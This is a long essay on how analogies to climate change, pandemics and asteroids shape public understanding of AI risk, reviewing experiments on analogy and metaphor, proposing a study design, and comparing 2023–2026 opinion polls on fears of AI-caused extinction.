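Other people thought of ordinary air pollution and suggested filters and stricter pollution controls, which do little about carbon dioxide. Some remembered from school that trees produce oxygen and feared that cutting down the forests would leave people with none to breathe. When the interviewers said that temperatures might rise by three to nine degrees Fahrenheit, one person thought it didn't sound so bad. People are used to much larger differences between summer and winter, and few know that the average temperature in the last ice age was only about nine degrees lower than today's.

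These people were reasoning by analogy without noticing. Both the ozone hole and global warming involve gases that people release and that damage the atmosphere, so they naturally applied what they knew about the ozone hole, including the role of spray cans, to global warming. As with Bill's thermostat, some of their conclusions were right, including that people were harming the atmosphere and should stop. But giving up spray cans was the wrong remedy, and an outdated one, since the US had banned most spray cans that used ozone-destroying gases a decade earlier. Few connected the greenhouse effect with burning fuel, though they easily understood the connection once the interviewers explained it.

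Fourteen interviews can't show how common a mistake is, but other researchers found the same mistakes. The risk researcher Ann Bostrom and colleagues (1994) reported in *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* that people confused the greenhouse effect with ozone depletion, and weather with climate, and often blamed spray cans and pollution in general for climate change. Some took the name "greenhouse effect" literally and expected a hot, steamy climate. In a companion survey, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) found that even well-educated people poorly understood the main role of carbon dioxide.

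The confusion has faded slowly. When researchers repeated the questions with a similar group in 2009, people rarely mentioned ozone as a cause of warming. Yet in a later American survey reported by Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, 73% thought that the ozone hole contributed at least a little to climate change. People may no longer think of ozone on their own but still agree that it is a cause when a survey question mentions it.

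Laypeople could make the same kind of mistake about AI. Someone who thinks of a dangerous AI system as a computer virus may expect antivirus software to deal with it. Someone who hears that AI is like climate change may even conclude that the danger is the electricity data centres use. That is a real problem, but solving it would not help anyone control an AI system. Kempton's interviews suggest that repeating the right term, even eight times, may not be enough, so a speaker should say early what the danger is not and check what the listener has understood.

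### Why steady emissions don't mean steady carbon dioxide

Another misunderstanding weakens the comparison's best lesson, that people should act early. John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney gave graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a summary of climate research and asked them to sketch the emissions that would stop carbon dioxide in the air from rising. *Comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub*, by Guy, Kashima and colleagues, reports that 70% drew emissions that stayed at current rates or increased.

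A small calculation shows why that can't work. Suppose the air holds 800 billion tonnes of carbon. People add 7.8 billion tonnes a year, and plants and oceans remove 3.1 billion. The total grows by 4.7 billion tonnes a year, so after ten years it is 847 billion, even though emissions never rose. If people cut emissions by a third, to 5.2 billion tonnes, the total still grows by 2.1 billion a year and reaches 821 billion. It stops growing only when emissions fall to 3.1 billion, a cut of about 60%. (In reality the amount that plants and oceans remove also changes over time, and emissions eventually have to fall close to zero.)

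The students seem to have assumed that the two curves should have the same shape, so that if carbon dioxide is to level off, emissions should level off too. Guy and colleagues suspected that the students made this mistake partly because the task used technical language and included five graphs when only one was needed. They simplified the task for Australian students and tested whether comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub helps. Students who read the two rates in plain words, with no comparison or graph, still answered 5.3 billion tonnes on average, when the right answer was 3.1 billion.

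People who make this mistake will think that climate change can be stopped fairly quickly once it becomes serious. Telling them that AI is like climate change may encourage them to wait, which is the opposite of what the speaker intended.

The same reasoning error could affect how people judge AI itself. If companies improve their systems at a constant rate, the systems still become more capable every year. And if AI's capabilities are growing faster than researchers' ability to control it, slowing the companies a little only makes the gap grow more slowly. Nobody can calculate how much slower would be slow enough, because capability and control can't be measured in units the way carbon can be measured in tonnes. But a layperson who hears that AI progress has "levelled off" needs to know whether the systems have stopped improving or are improving at a steady pace.

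### Does knowing more science help people agree?

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues tested about 1,500 American adults on basic science and mathematics and asked them how serious a risk climate change posed. On average, higher scorers were slightly less concerned, but the pattern depended on their values. Among people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, higher scorers were less concerned, while among those who favoured equality and collective action, they were if anything more concerned. The two groups were furthest apart among the highest scorers, which suggests that misunderstandings are not the main reason people disagree about climate change.

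Kahan's explanation is that a person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate but can lose them their friends' respect. People therefore have a reason to believe what their group believes, and those who are good with evidence are better at finding support for those beliefs.

Later studies challenge the explanation more than the pattern. Kahan and colleagues measured general science knowledge, which need not include knowing what causes warming. Shi, Visschers and colleagues asked people in six countries about climate change itself, and those who knew more about its causes tended to be more concerned (*Knowledge as a driver of public perceptions about climate change reassessed*, 2016). Kahan's team also ran an experiment in which people who were good with numbers seemed to use that skill selectively, to reach conclusions that suited their politics. Persson and colleagues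 tried to repeat the experiment and did not confirm that such people were more biased than others (*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, 2021). Well-informed people on each side may also disagree without bending the evidence, because they trust different sources.

In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found a similar pattern in other American data. More educated people were further apart on climate change, human evolution and stem cell research, but there was little sign of political division over genetically modified food or nanotechnology. Education seems to go with polarisation only once views on a subject have become a sign of a person's political side. Whether teaching people about AI would bring their views closer together may therefore depend on whether AI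 risk becomes such a subject.

### Would the comparison make AI risk partisan?

Some people who want the public to worry about AI avoid mentioning climate change. They accept that the comparison might persuade people on the left, but expect people on the right to conclude that AI risk is another left-wing cause. Others have replied that almost any danger familiar enough to be useful in a comparison is already political.

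The worry is reasonable, at least in the United States. The title of Strom's conservative commentary listed climate change with COVID-19 and Y2K, and readers who share its view will probably trust this comparison no more than the one with February 2020. The climate comparison may also raise the suspicion that scientists exaggerate to get funding.

But climate change was not at first a partisan subject. Sixty percent of the people Kempton interviewed had voted for the Republican George Bush, and most of his interviewees readily accepted that human activity could change the weather. In 1997, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to tell the polling company Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 the gap was more than 30 percentage points. Politicians and commentators in the two parties had taken opposite sides in those years, though the physics had not changed.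 The same could happen to AI even if nobody compared it with climate change, and polls already offer some evidence of how far apart the parties are on AI.

A single comparison with climate change in a speech or article probably influences people much less than what party leaders say. It could still put off some listeners, though, and a speaker can usually make the same point without it. For example, someone who wants governments to act before the evidence is complete can say that losing control of an AI system might be irreversible. This reason applies directly to AI, so a listener can judge it without having an opinion about climate change.

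## Experiments on whether comparisons help people understand a risk

Researchers can test whether a comparison helps people understand a risk by choosing at random who reads it, asking everyone the same questions, and comparing the two groups' answers. Readers who understand the risk better draw more correct conclusions about it. A comparison can also alarm readers, making them worry more or want stronger action, and it can have either effect without the other.

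### Noticing a useful comparison

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they passed through, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Some students first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. A whole army would set off the mines on the roads to it, so he sends small groups down all the roads at once.

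In one experiment, 76% of the students who read the general's story and were told it might help found the solution, compared with 8% of those who read no story. In another experiment, 27 students memorised the general's story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly to test their recall. When told that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 of 12 students (92%) solved the problem. Only 3 of the 15 students who weren't told this (20%) solved it, although they remembered the story just as well. Two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 noticed the connection.

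The sample was only 27 students, but the pattern is common. Pedone et al. (2001) report that in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, about 10% of people solved the problem with no story, about 30% after reading one, and roughly another 50% after a hint to use the story. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, later found the same benefit from a hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) add that people use a comparison unprompted much less often when the two cases come from different fields and look unlike each other, as in the film experiment Gentner described.

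Pandemics and AI systems look different, so someone who knows a lot about pandemics may not apply any of that knowledge to AI until another person suggests it. A speaker who draws the comparison gives listeners the kind of hint that most of the students needed.

A hint also narrows people's thinking. Students who had read the general's story suggested an average of 1.17 other solutions, compared with 2.12 among those who had read no story. Only 2% of those who had read it thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 28% of those who had read no story. One student said he liked his first solution so much that it was hard to come up with others. The asteroid comparison may narrow people's thinking about AI in the same way.

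A parallel case can also suggest a wrong answer. In a further experiment, students had to work out for themselves how the general could take the fortress. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 went on to suggest spreading the radiation out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. That can't work, because the rays still do as much harm to the healthy tissue as to the tumour. (The instructions asked for every idea, so some students may not have believed in this one.)

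### Climate change as an illness, a disaster and a trial

Raimi, Stern and Maki (2017), in *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding*, tested comparisons for a real risk. In June 2015 they recruited 400 American adults online and gave each person one of four passages about climate change. One likened it to a disease, with the reader as the patient's guardian. Another likened preparing for it to protecting a house from flood and fire, and a third to a court case with the reader on the jury. The fourth made no comparison. The researchers excluded 47 people who failed a question about which comparison they had read, disproportionately from the courtroom group.

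Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements about seven features of climate change that the researchers thought people needed to understand before deciding what to do about it. The table shows how the medical comparison changed the answers. The middle column compares conservatives in the first study who read the medical comparison with conservatives who read no comparison. The last column combines all participants from that study and a second one, and gives the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

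| Feature of climate change | Change among conservatives, first study (points) | Change among everyone, both studies (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| It is happening and people are largely the cause | +0.45 | 0.08 |
| It will get worse if nothing is done | +0.45 | 0.15 |
| It is hard to reverse | no clear change | 0.13 |
| It may cause catastrophes greater than any before | +0.58 | 0.17 |
| It is hard to predict when and where serious damage will occur | no clear change | 0.07 |
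| Trade-off: what causes it also brings comfort and convenience | +0.53 | 0.11 |
| Trade-off: stopping it would be very disruptive | no clear change | 0.01 |
| Reducing the causes reduces all the harms together | +0.55 | 0.19 |

In the first study, conservatives who read the medical comparison agreed more on five of the eight measures, and moderates on two. Liberals' answers did not change, perhaps because most of them already agreed.

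The other comparisons had less effect. The one about protecting a house increased agreement that reducing the causes matters (by 0.31 points) but had no other clear effect. The courtroom comparison also increased agreement with that statement, by 0.50 points, and with the one about unprecedented catastrophes, by 0.29. But it reduced agreement that the damage is hard to predict, by 0.74 points among conservatives and 0.37 among moderates. The damage is in fact hard to predict, so the comparison left people less well informed on this point. It may have made the subject seem more settled than it is because jurors have to reach a verdict.

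Some of the statements are reasons to act, while others, such as those about uncertainty and trade-offs, can be reasons to hold back. A passage that only alarmed people should increase agreement with the reasons to act. The medical comparison also made conservatives more willing to agree that the activities behind climate change bring comfort and convenience, which looks more like understanding than alarm.

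In December 2015, Raimi and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the medical comparison and a final sample of 190 people. Almost all the effects on beliefs disappeared, though a new one appeared among liberals, who agreed more that the damage is hard to predict if they had read the comparison. The comparison did not change whether people wanted to act quickly or wait, or their support for nine policies such as a fuel tax and an international treaty. This is weak evidence that better understanding would leave policy views unchanged, because the comparison had hardly changed anyone's understanding.

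The researchers wondered whether conservatives were more open to the subject in warm weather, or whether the presidential campaign had hardened opinions by December. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because the first study tested three comparisons on eight measures, for everyone together and then by political views, with fewer than 100 people in each group.

When Raimi and colleagues combined the two studies, none of the medical comparison's average effects reached 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call small. With a difference of that size, a random member of the higher-scoring group will outscore a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The average effects were also not clearly different from zero. Among conservatives, the combined effects were somewhat larger, between 0.22 and 0.30 on the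 five measures that had changed in the first study, but the only one clearly above zero was the effect on the belief that climate change will get worse if nothing is done.

In both studies, people who read the comparison rated their passage about 0.7 points more helpful, on a five-point scale, than those who read the plain version. But they did no better on a test of what causes climate change. An audience may therefore say a comparison helped even if they learned very little from it.

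### The atmosphere as a bathtub

The bathtub experiment had a clearer measure of understanding, because its question had a correct answer. Guy and colleagues asked people what level emissions would have to fall to for carbon dioxide in the air to stop rising (see the section on climate change). The answer was 3.1 billion tonnes of carbon a year, the amount that plants and oceans remove.

In the first study, half of 100 Australian students read about someone running contaminated water through a bath. The water keeps rising after they turn the tap down a little, and levels off only when it flows in as fast as it drains out. Those students then matched the parts of the bath with the parts of the carbon cycle. The question gave the current rates in words to half the students and used a graph for the others.

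The bathtub analogy helped students who were given the rates in words. Their average answer was 3.9 billion tonnes with the analogy and 5.3 billion without it, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The analogy didn't help students who were given the graph. They averaged 6.1 billion with it and 5.2 billion without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Even with the analogy and the rates in words, only 17% of students gave exactly the right answer.

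This effect is much larger than any that Raimi and colleagues found when they combined their studies. The bathtub and the atmosphere share the relation that the question is about, and the matching task made students work out how the two correspond. But the materials also explained directly how carbon builds up in the air, so the bathtub comparison may not account for the whole effect.

Of the students who read about the bath, 81% wanted to start dealing with climate change now even at significant cost, compared with 52% of the others. Better understanding does not explain the difference, because students who wanted to act now understood the problem as badly as those who preferred cheap, gradual steps. Their average answers were 5.2 billion and 5.1 billion tonnes. Something else about the materials must have increased support, possibly the story itself, in which toxic water nearly overflows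 into the reader's home.

The second study, with 335 members of the Australian public, had different results. The bathtub comparison lowered the average answer from 5.8 to 5.1 billion tonnes, whether people got words or a graph. Replacing the graph with words lowered it more, from 6.1 to 4.9 billion. Combining the bathtub comparison with words worked best for people who had finished school but not gone to university, who averaged 3.9 billion. Among university-educated people, only the change from graph to words made a clear difference.

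Support for action did not increase overall this time. Among the 37 people who had not finished school, those who read about the bath were less likely to want action now (12%, compared with 35%), though the group is too small to support a firm conclusion. As with the students, people who wanted stronger action did not give significantly better answers.

Small changes to a comparison can matter too. Guy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by other researchers that tested two comparisons for the same problem. People who read about keeping the air in a leaky mattress steady overestimated permissible emissions the least. People who imagined the atmosphere as a balloon with one opening for air to enter and another for it to leave overestimated them the most, even more than people given no comparison. Logically, the balloon matches the atmosphere about as well as the mattress does, so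 checking the logic of a comparison for AI isn't enough to tell whether it will help.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Even a comparison of one or two words might influence people. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky first asked 28 people how to deal with either a real virus infecting a city or a real wild beast preying on one. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading, while everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it.

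Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave people a report that called rising crime in the fictional city of Addison either a beast or a virus, and asked them what the city should do. More than 70% of those who read about a beast suggested enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, compared with about 55% of those who read about a virus. Both versions gave the same facts about crime, so this was a framing effect, and it didn't help people understand crime in Addison any better.

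Readers seldom noticed the influence. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor affected even people who could not remember which one they had read. People asked to compare the two metaphors could see that the beast suggested enforcement and the virus suggested reform. This is a reason to give an audience two comparisons for AI instead of one, since the contrast makes it easier to see what each assumes.

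The linguist Gerard Steen and colleagues then tried to reproduce the effect and failed. Their four experiments, reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), added a version of the report with no metaphor, which the original experiments had lacked. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, but it made no difference whether the report mentioned a beast, a virus or neither.

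Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied with new experiments in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They found that opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, but the metaphors still had an effect, especially when they appeared early in the report. They had to be applied to crime itself, as thinking about a beast or a virus beforehand made no difference.

Both teams may be right about their own experiments. The effect depends on where the word appears in a text, and one careful team could not find it in four attempts. It is probably small in ordinary life, where people meet many metaphors for the same thing, so a single comparison of AI with a virus or an asteroid is unlikely to do much to settle a listener's opinion.

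### What people already compare AI to

Most people already have their own comparison for AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief.

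They also scored each answer for how human, warm and competent it made AI sound. For example, they measured how human a metaphor was by using a language model to estimate whether "he is a teacher" was a more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". Over the period, human-likeness scores rose by 34% and warmth scores by 41%.

People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Together, the metaphors and scores accounted for 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to use AI, which is a fairly strong link for a measure based on completing one sentence.

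But the survey's participants chose their own metaphors, so calling AI a thief may make people distrust it, or people who already distrust it may choose that word. Trust is also different from a judgement about existential risk. Someone can trust a chatbot to check a contract and still fear what later AI systems might do, and someone who calls AI a thief may be thinking of artists' copyright.

### Human-sounding language and frightening articles

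Critics often object to words that make AI sound human, such as "think" and "decide". They worry that this language leads readers to overestimate what AI can do or to fear it for the wrong reasons. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, an experiment with 815 Americans.

Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. The chatbot articles came in two versions, one saying that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well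 safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society.

The researchers reported their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the results are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the combined results favoured the hypothesis that human-sounding language makes no difference, and the remaining outcome was inconclusive. Participants read only a few pages, so the wording might still affect people who encounter it every day for years.

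A separate group of 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. This group did change its views, thinking worse of AI's effect on society (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and having less confidence in safety testing (about 37). These Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence that answers changed, not the size of the change.

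The result was inconclusive for the question closest to existential risk, which was whether people might lose control of AI. The articles clearly made readers gloomier about AI in general, but it is less clear that they convinced anyone of the danger they described.

There are reasons for caution even about the clear results. Hou and colleagues compared this group's answers before and after reading, but did not compare them with another group's. The questions about safety testing were also different the second time, and everyone got them in the same order, so the later ones may simply have prompted more pessimistic answers. The change in answers about society is more convincing because that question was identical both times.

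After reading the packet, people also used slightly more human terms when they described a chatbot in their own words. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and elsewhere in the paper they call a factor of 2.9 weak.

One of the frightening articles compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. Readers saw the comparison alongside pages of argument, so its effect can't be separated from that of the arguments. The experiment tested whether readers had followed the articles and then recorded their opinions, so it did not show that they understood the risk any better.

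### Jobs, children and extinction

Campaigners, by contrast, test messages to find out what will make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise the public and that campaigners should talk about harms closer to home. The writers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners.

In an October 2025 experiment, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. Overall, they found messages about jobs and children the most compelling and those about existential risk the least. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, though it came fourth of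 six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method makes people choose between messages, so it separates ones that everyone might otherwise rate as "very important". But some message has to come last even if all 18 are persuasive, so the ranking can't show that warnings about extinction have no effect. The Doomsday readers' answers suggest that such warnings have some effect.

Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been about zero, meaning people picked its messages as the most and least compelling about equally often. A better message about existential risk might similarly have improved the existential risk theme's score.

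Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and ignore dangers they can't relate to their own lives. Any of these may be true, but the test did not measure them. Avoiding thoughts of death can't be the whole explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also involve mass death and did moderately well. People can picture a bomb, which supports the idea that they ignore dangers they can't relate to.

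None of this shows which messages give people a more accurate idea of AI. Someone may find a message about jobs compelling because they already worry about their job, and learn nothing from it about whether AI could end civilisation. A campaign that follows this advice might win support for regulating AI from people who have never considered that question.

### The missing experiment

These studies were about tumours, climate change and crime, so they give only indirect evidence on comparing AI with asteroids, pandemics or climate change. None of them gave people one of those comparisons and then asked them to judge the risk from AI. Hou and colleagues note that few controlled experiments of any kind measure how language affects people's views of AI.

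A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could write a plain explanation of how people might lose control of AI, including the main objections, and randomly assign participants to four groups. Three groups would read the explanation with a comparison added, one with asteroids, one with pandemics and one with climate change. The fourth would read a version of the same length that made the same points without a comparison.

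Researchers can test people's understanding by checking the conclusions they draw from what they read, since nobody can mark an estimate of extinction as right or wrong. Each comparison can lead to particular mistakes about AI. People who read about the asteroid might agree that one successful project would end the danger for good, or that scientists will soon know whether the catastrophe is coming. People who read about the pandemic might think that a system able to do ten times as much must be ten times as dangerous. People who read about climate change might expect most of the danger to disappear if nine of the ten leading companies stopped. Every participant should judge all of these statements, mixed with true ones, so that agreeing with everything doesn't improve their score.

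The researchers would measure alarm separately, by asking how worried people are, what probability they give the risk and which policies they support. If the asteroid comparison made people more worried but also more likely to expect a single project to solve the problem, it would have alarmed them without helping them understand the risk.

A second stage could test whether people respond sensibly to evidence. Half of each group would read that researchers had found a reliable way to detect hidden goals in AI systems, and the other half would see a frightening picture of a robot. People who had understood the explanation should lower their estimates of the risk after reading about the detection method, but not change them after seeing the picture. A comparison that helps people understand the risk should make that difference larger.

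The experiment would need many more people than most of those described here. Raimi and colleagues calculated that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 250 people per group. The standard formula gives nearly 400 per group, or about 1,600 for the four groups. The second stage splits each group in half, so it would need twice as many. The researchers should also say in advance which results they expect, because with this many questions a few differences will appear by chance. They should ask the questions again a month later, since a comparison is not much use if people soon forget it.

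## What opinion surveys show about public concern

Between 13 September and 13 October 2026, pollsters asked Americans at least three times whether AI might wipe out humanity. The share who seemed worried was 63% in the first poll, 73% in the second and 33% in the third. The results differed because the pollsters asked different questions, not because people changed their minds that fast.

### Why the autumn polls disagree

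The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining respondents, about 15%, presumably didn't know.

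Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% had little concern or none. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

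ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. According to ABC's report, published in The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. That figure probably combines the answers "high" and "very high", since a Czech report on the same poll, iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, describes people rating other risks as "high or very high".

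Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century. She could tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because 5% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. She might tell Public First that the risk is moderate. She would probably not tell Ipsos that it is high, since she thinks extinction is unlikely. With the same belief, she would count as worried in two of the polls but not in the third.

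Someone else with the same 5% estimate might call the risk high, as most people would if told their plane had a 5% chance of crashing. "High risk" can mean that something will probably happen or that the chance is too great to accept. "Concerned" is just as ambiguous, because it can describe how likely people think extinction is or how bad they think it would be. Quinnipiac's wording also makes it easy to agree, because only someone untroubled even by the idea that some future system *could potentially* threaten survival would reject it outright.

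Most of the gap between the Politico and ABC figures comes from people who chose "moderate". Without them, the Politico figure falls from 63% to 37%, close to ABC's 33%. A middle option also attracts people who have no firm view and don't want to say so. The two polls are therefore consistent, and both suggest that about a third of American adults regard the risk as serious. The 63% and the 73% include many people who are much less worried.

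Some of the public's worry is about what people will do with AI. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll, published on 18 September, in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. These results are compatible, because people who worry about both had to pick one in the Quinnipiac poll. But a person who fears for human survival may be thinking of terrorists with a new weapon rather than of humans losing control of AI.

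The options offered also affect answers to policy questions. In the Politico poll, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some of Politico's 48% may also have wanted only to slow down, since their choice was between pausing and continuing. CBS News, too, concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

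### How much comes from the question itself

In April 2023, YouGov (2023), an online polling company, asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Critics pointed out that respondents had just answered a question about pausing AI research, and that its mention of "profound risks to society and humanity" might have alarmed them.

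YouGov tested this later that month with another 1,000 people. It moved the question about a pause to the end, asked about eight other possible causes of extinction as well as AI, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. The result was almost the same, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. YouGov also randomly assigned three wordings of the question about a pause. Support was similar for all three, at 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it cited the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% when it also gave their critics' view.

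In the same poll, a quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, and 31% said the same about a worldwide inability to have children. One in ten were concerned about all nine dangers in the poll. Some people seem to say they are concerned about almost any catastrophe a pollster names, perhaps because it sounds callous to say otherwise. This probably explains some of the 46% who were concerned about AI, but not all of it, since that figure is well above the 25% for aliens.

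YouGov had also asked, before naming any cause, how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general. Only 43% were at least somewhat concerned, but 66% were then concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. So at least 23% of the sample were worried about nuclear weapons ending the human race but had not said they were worried about its end in general. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more likely than the general event that includes it. A kinder explanation is that the later question reminded people of a danger they had forgotten. Either way, naming a cause raises the number of people who say they are worried, and every poll about AI names AI as a cause.

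Survey respondents also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Android Central reported a 2025 poll in which 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 60% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would help solve problems such as cancer and climate change. At least 13% must have thought both were likely. These views are compatible, since AI could cure cancer and then kill everyone, and some people who take the risk seriously expect that. But few people who thought humanity was likely to be destroyed would also expect climate change to be stopped, so some respondents were probably just agreeing that AI will be powerful.

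Fewer people say AI is likely to cause human extinction when the question sets a time limit. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023. It found that 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Most of the headline figures come from questions with no time limit, so they count together people who fear for their own lives and people who are thinking of the distant future.

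### AI against asteroids, pandemics and climate change

In the April 2023 YouGov poll, AI ranked fifth of nine dangers, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. But its rank depends on whether pollsters ask people to rate each danger, choose from a list or name dangers themselves.

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an August 2025 survey in which 1,128 Americans could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. From 31 July to 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down, without a list to choose from, three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". The table compares the results.

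| Danger | Concerned that it will end humanity (US, April 2023) | Picked from a list, up to three (US, August 2025) | Named without a list (Britain, summer 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% | 58% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% | 37% |
| AI | 46% | 16% | 9% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% | 25% (all cosmic events) |

More people were concerned about AI than about asteroids when they rated each danger separately. When people had to choose or give their own answers, more named asteroids than AI. Pandemics and climate change ranked above AI in all three surveys. The surveys took place in different years and two countries, so the columns can't be compared exactly, but the question format makes a large difference. For example, only 2% of Americans picked an alien invasion from the list, compared with the 25% who had said they were concerned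 about one.

Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons why fewer people name AI unprompted than choose it from a list, as 17% did in an earlier British YouGov poll. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible when a pollster mentions it, or they may think of it but leave it out because they expect to look silly. Climate change rose from 38% with the list to 58% without, partly because people who wrote their own answers nearly always gave three. In an earlier survey by another group that asked the same kind of open question, about 11% of Dutch and 7% of American respondents named AI. Nobody seems to have asked the question again since the events of 2026. Doing so would show whether AI now comes to people's minds without prompting.

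Each year, researchers at Chapman University in California ask Americans how much they fear a long list of things, from everyday problems to catastrophes. The most recent survey, in 2026, was the first to include AI. Corrupt government officials ranked first at 61.1%, according to Popular Science. "AI harming the political process" ranked third at 51.9%, level with another world war, and 49.7% feared that AI would hurt the economy. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* noted that both AI fears ranked above climate change, though the fear of AI replacing people at work ranked just below it.

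The two AI fears that ranked above climate change were about elections and the economy, and neither involves extinction. Their rank therefore doesn't establish that Americans now think AI is more dangerous than climate change. The order is also uncertain. The survey had just over 1,200 respondents and a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, so Popular Science called the order from third to tenth place a toss-up. Chapman collected the answers in the spring, before the Hugging Face intrusion.

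In the ABC poll too, fewer people saw a high risk of extinction than of nearer dangers. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% that economic inequality would grow. Almost anyone would consider these more likely than extinction, so people who put extinction last were ranking the dangers sensibly. The ranking is a better sign of judgement than any single percentage, because someone who simply agreed with everything would have rated all five dangers the same.

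### How far apart are the parties?

The Politico poll suggested that Americans on both sides shared the fear. Seventy percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and that nearly equal shares called the risk moderate. The main difference was that 26% of Harris voters called the risk significant, compared with 17% of Trump voters.

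A month later, the partisan gap looked wider in the ABC poll. Forty percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans.

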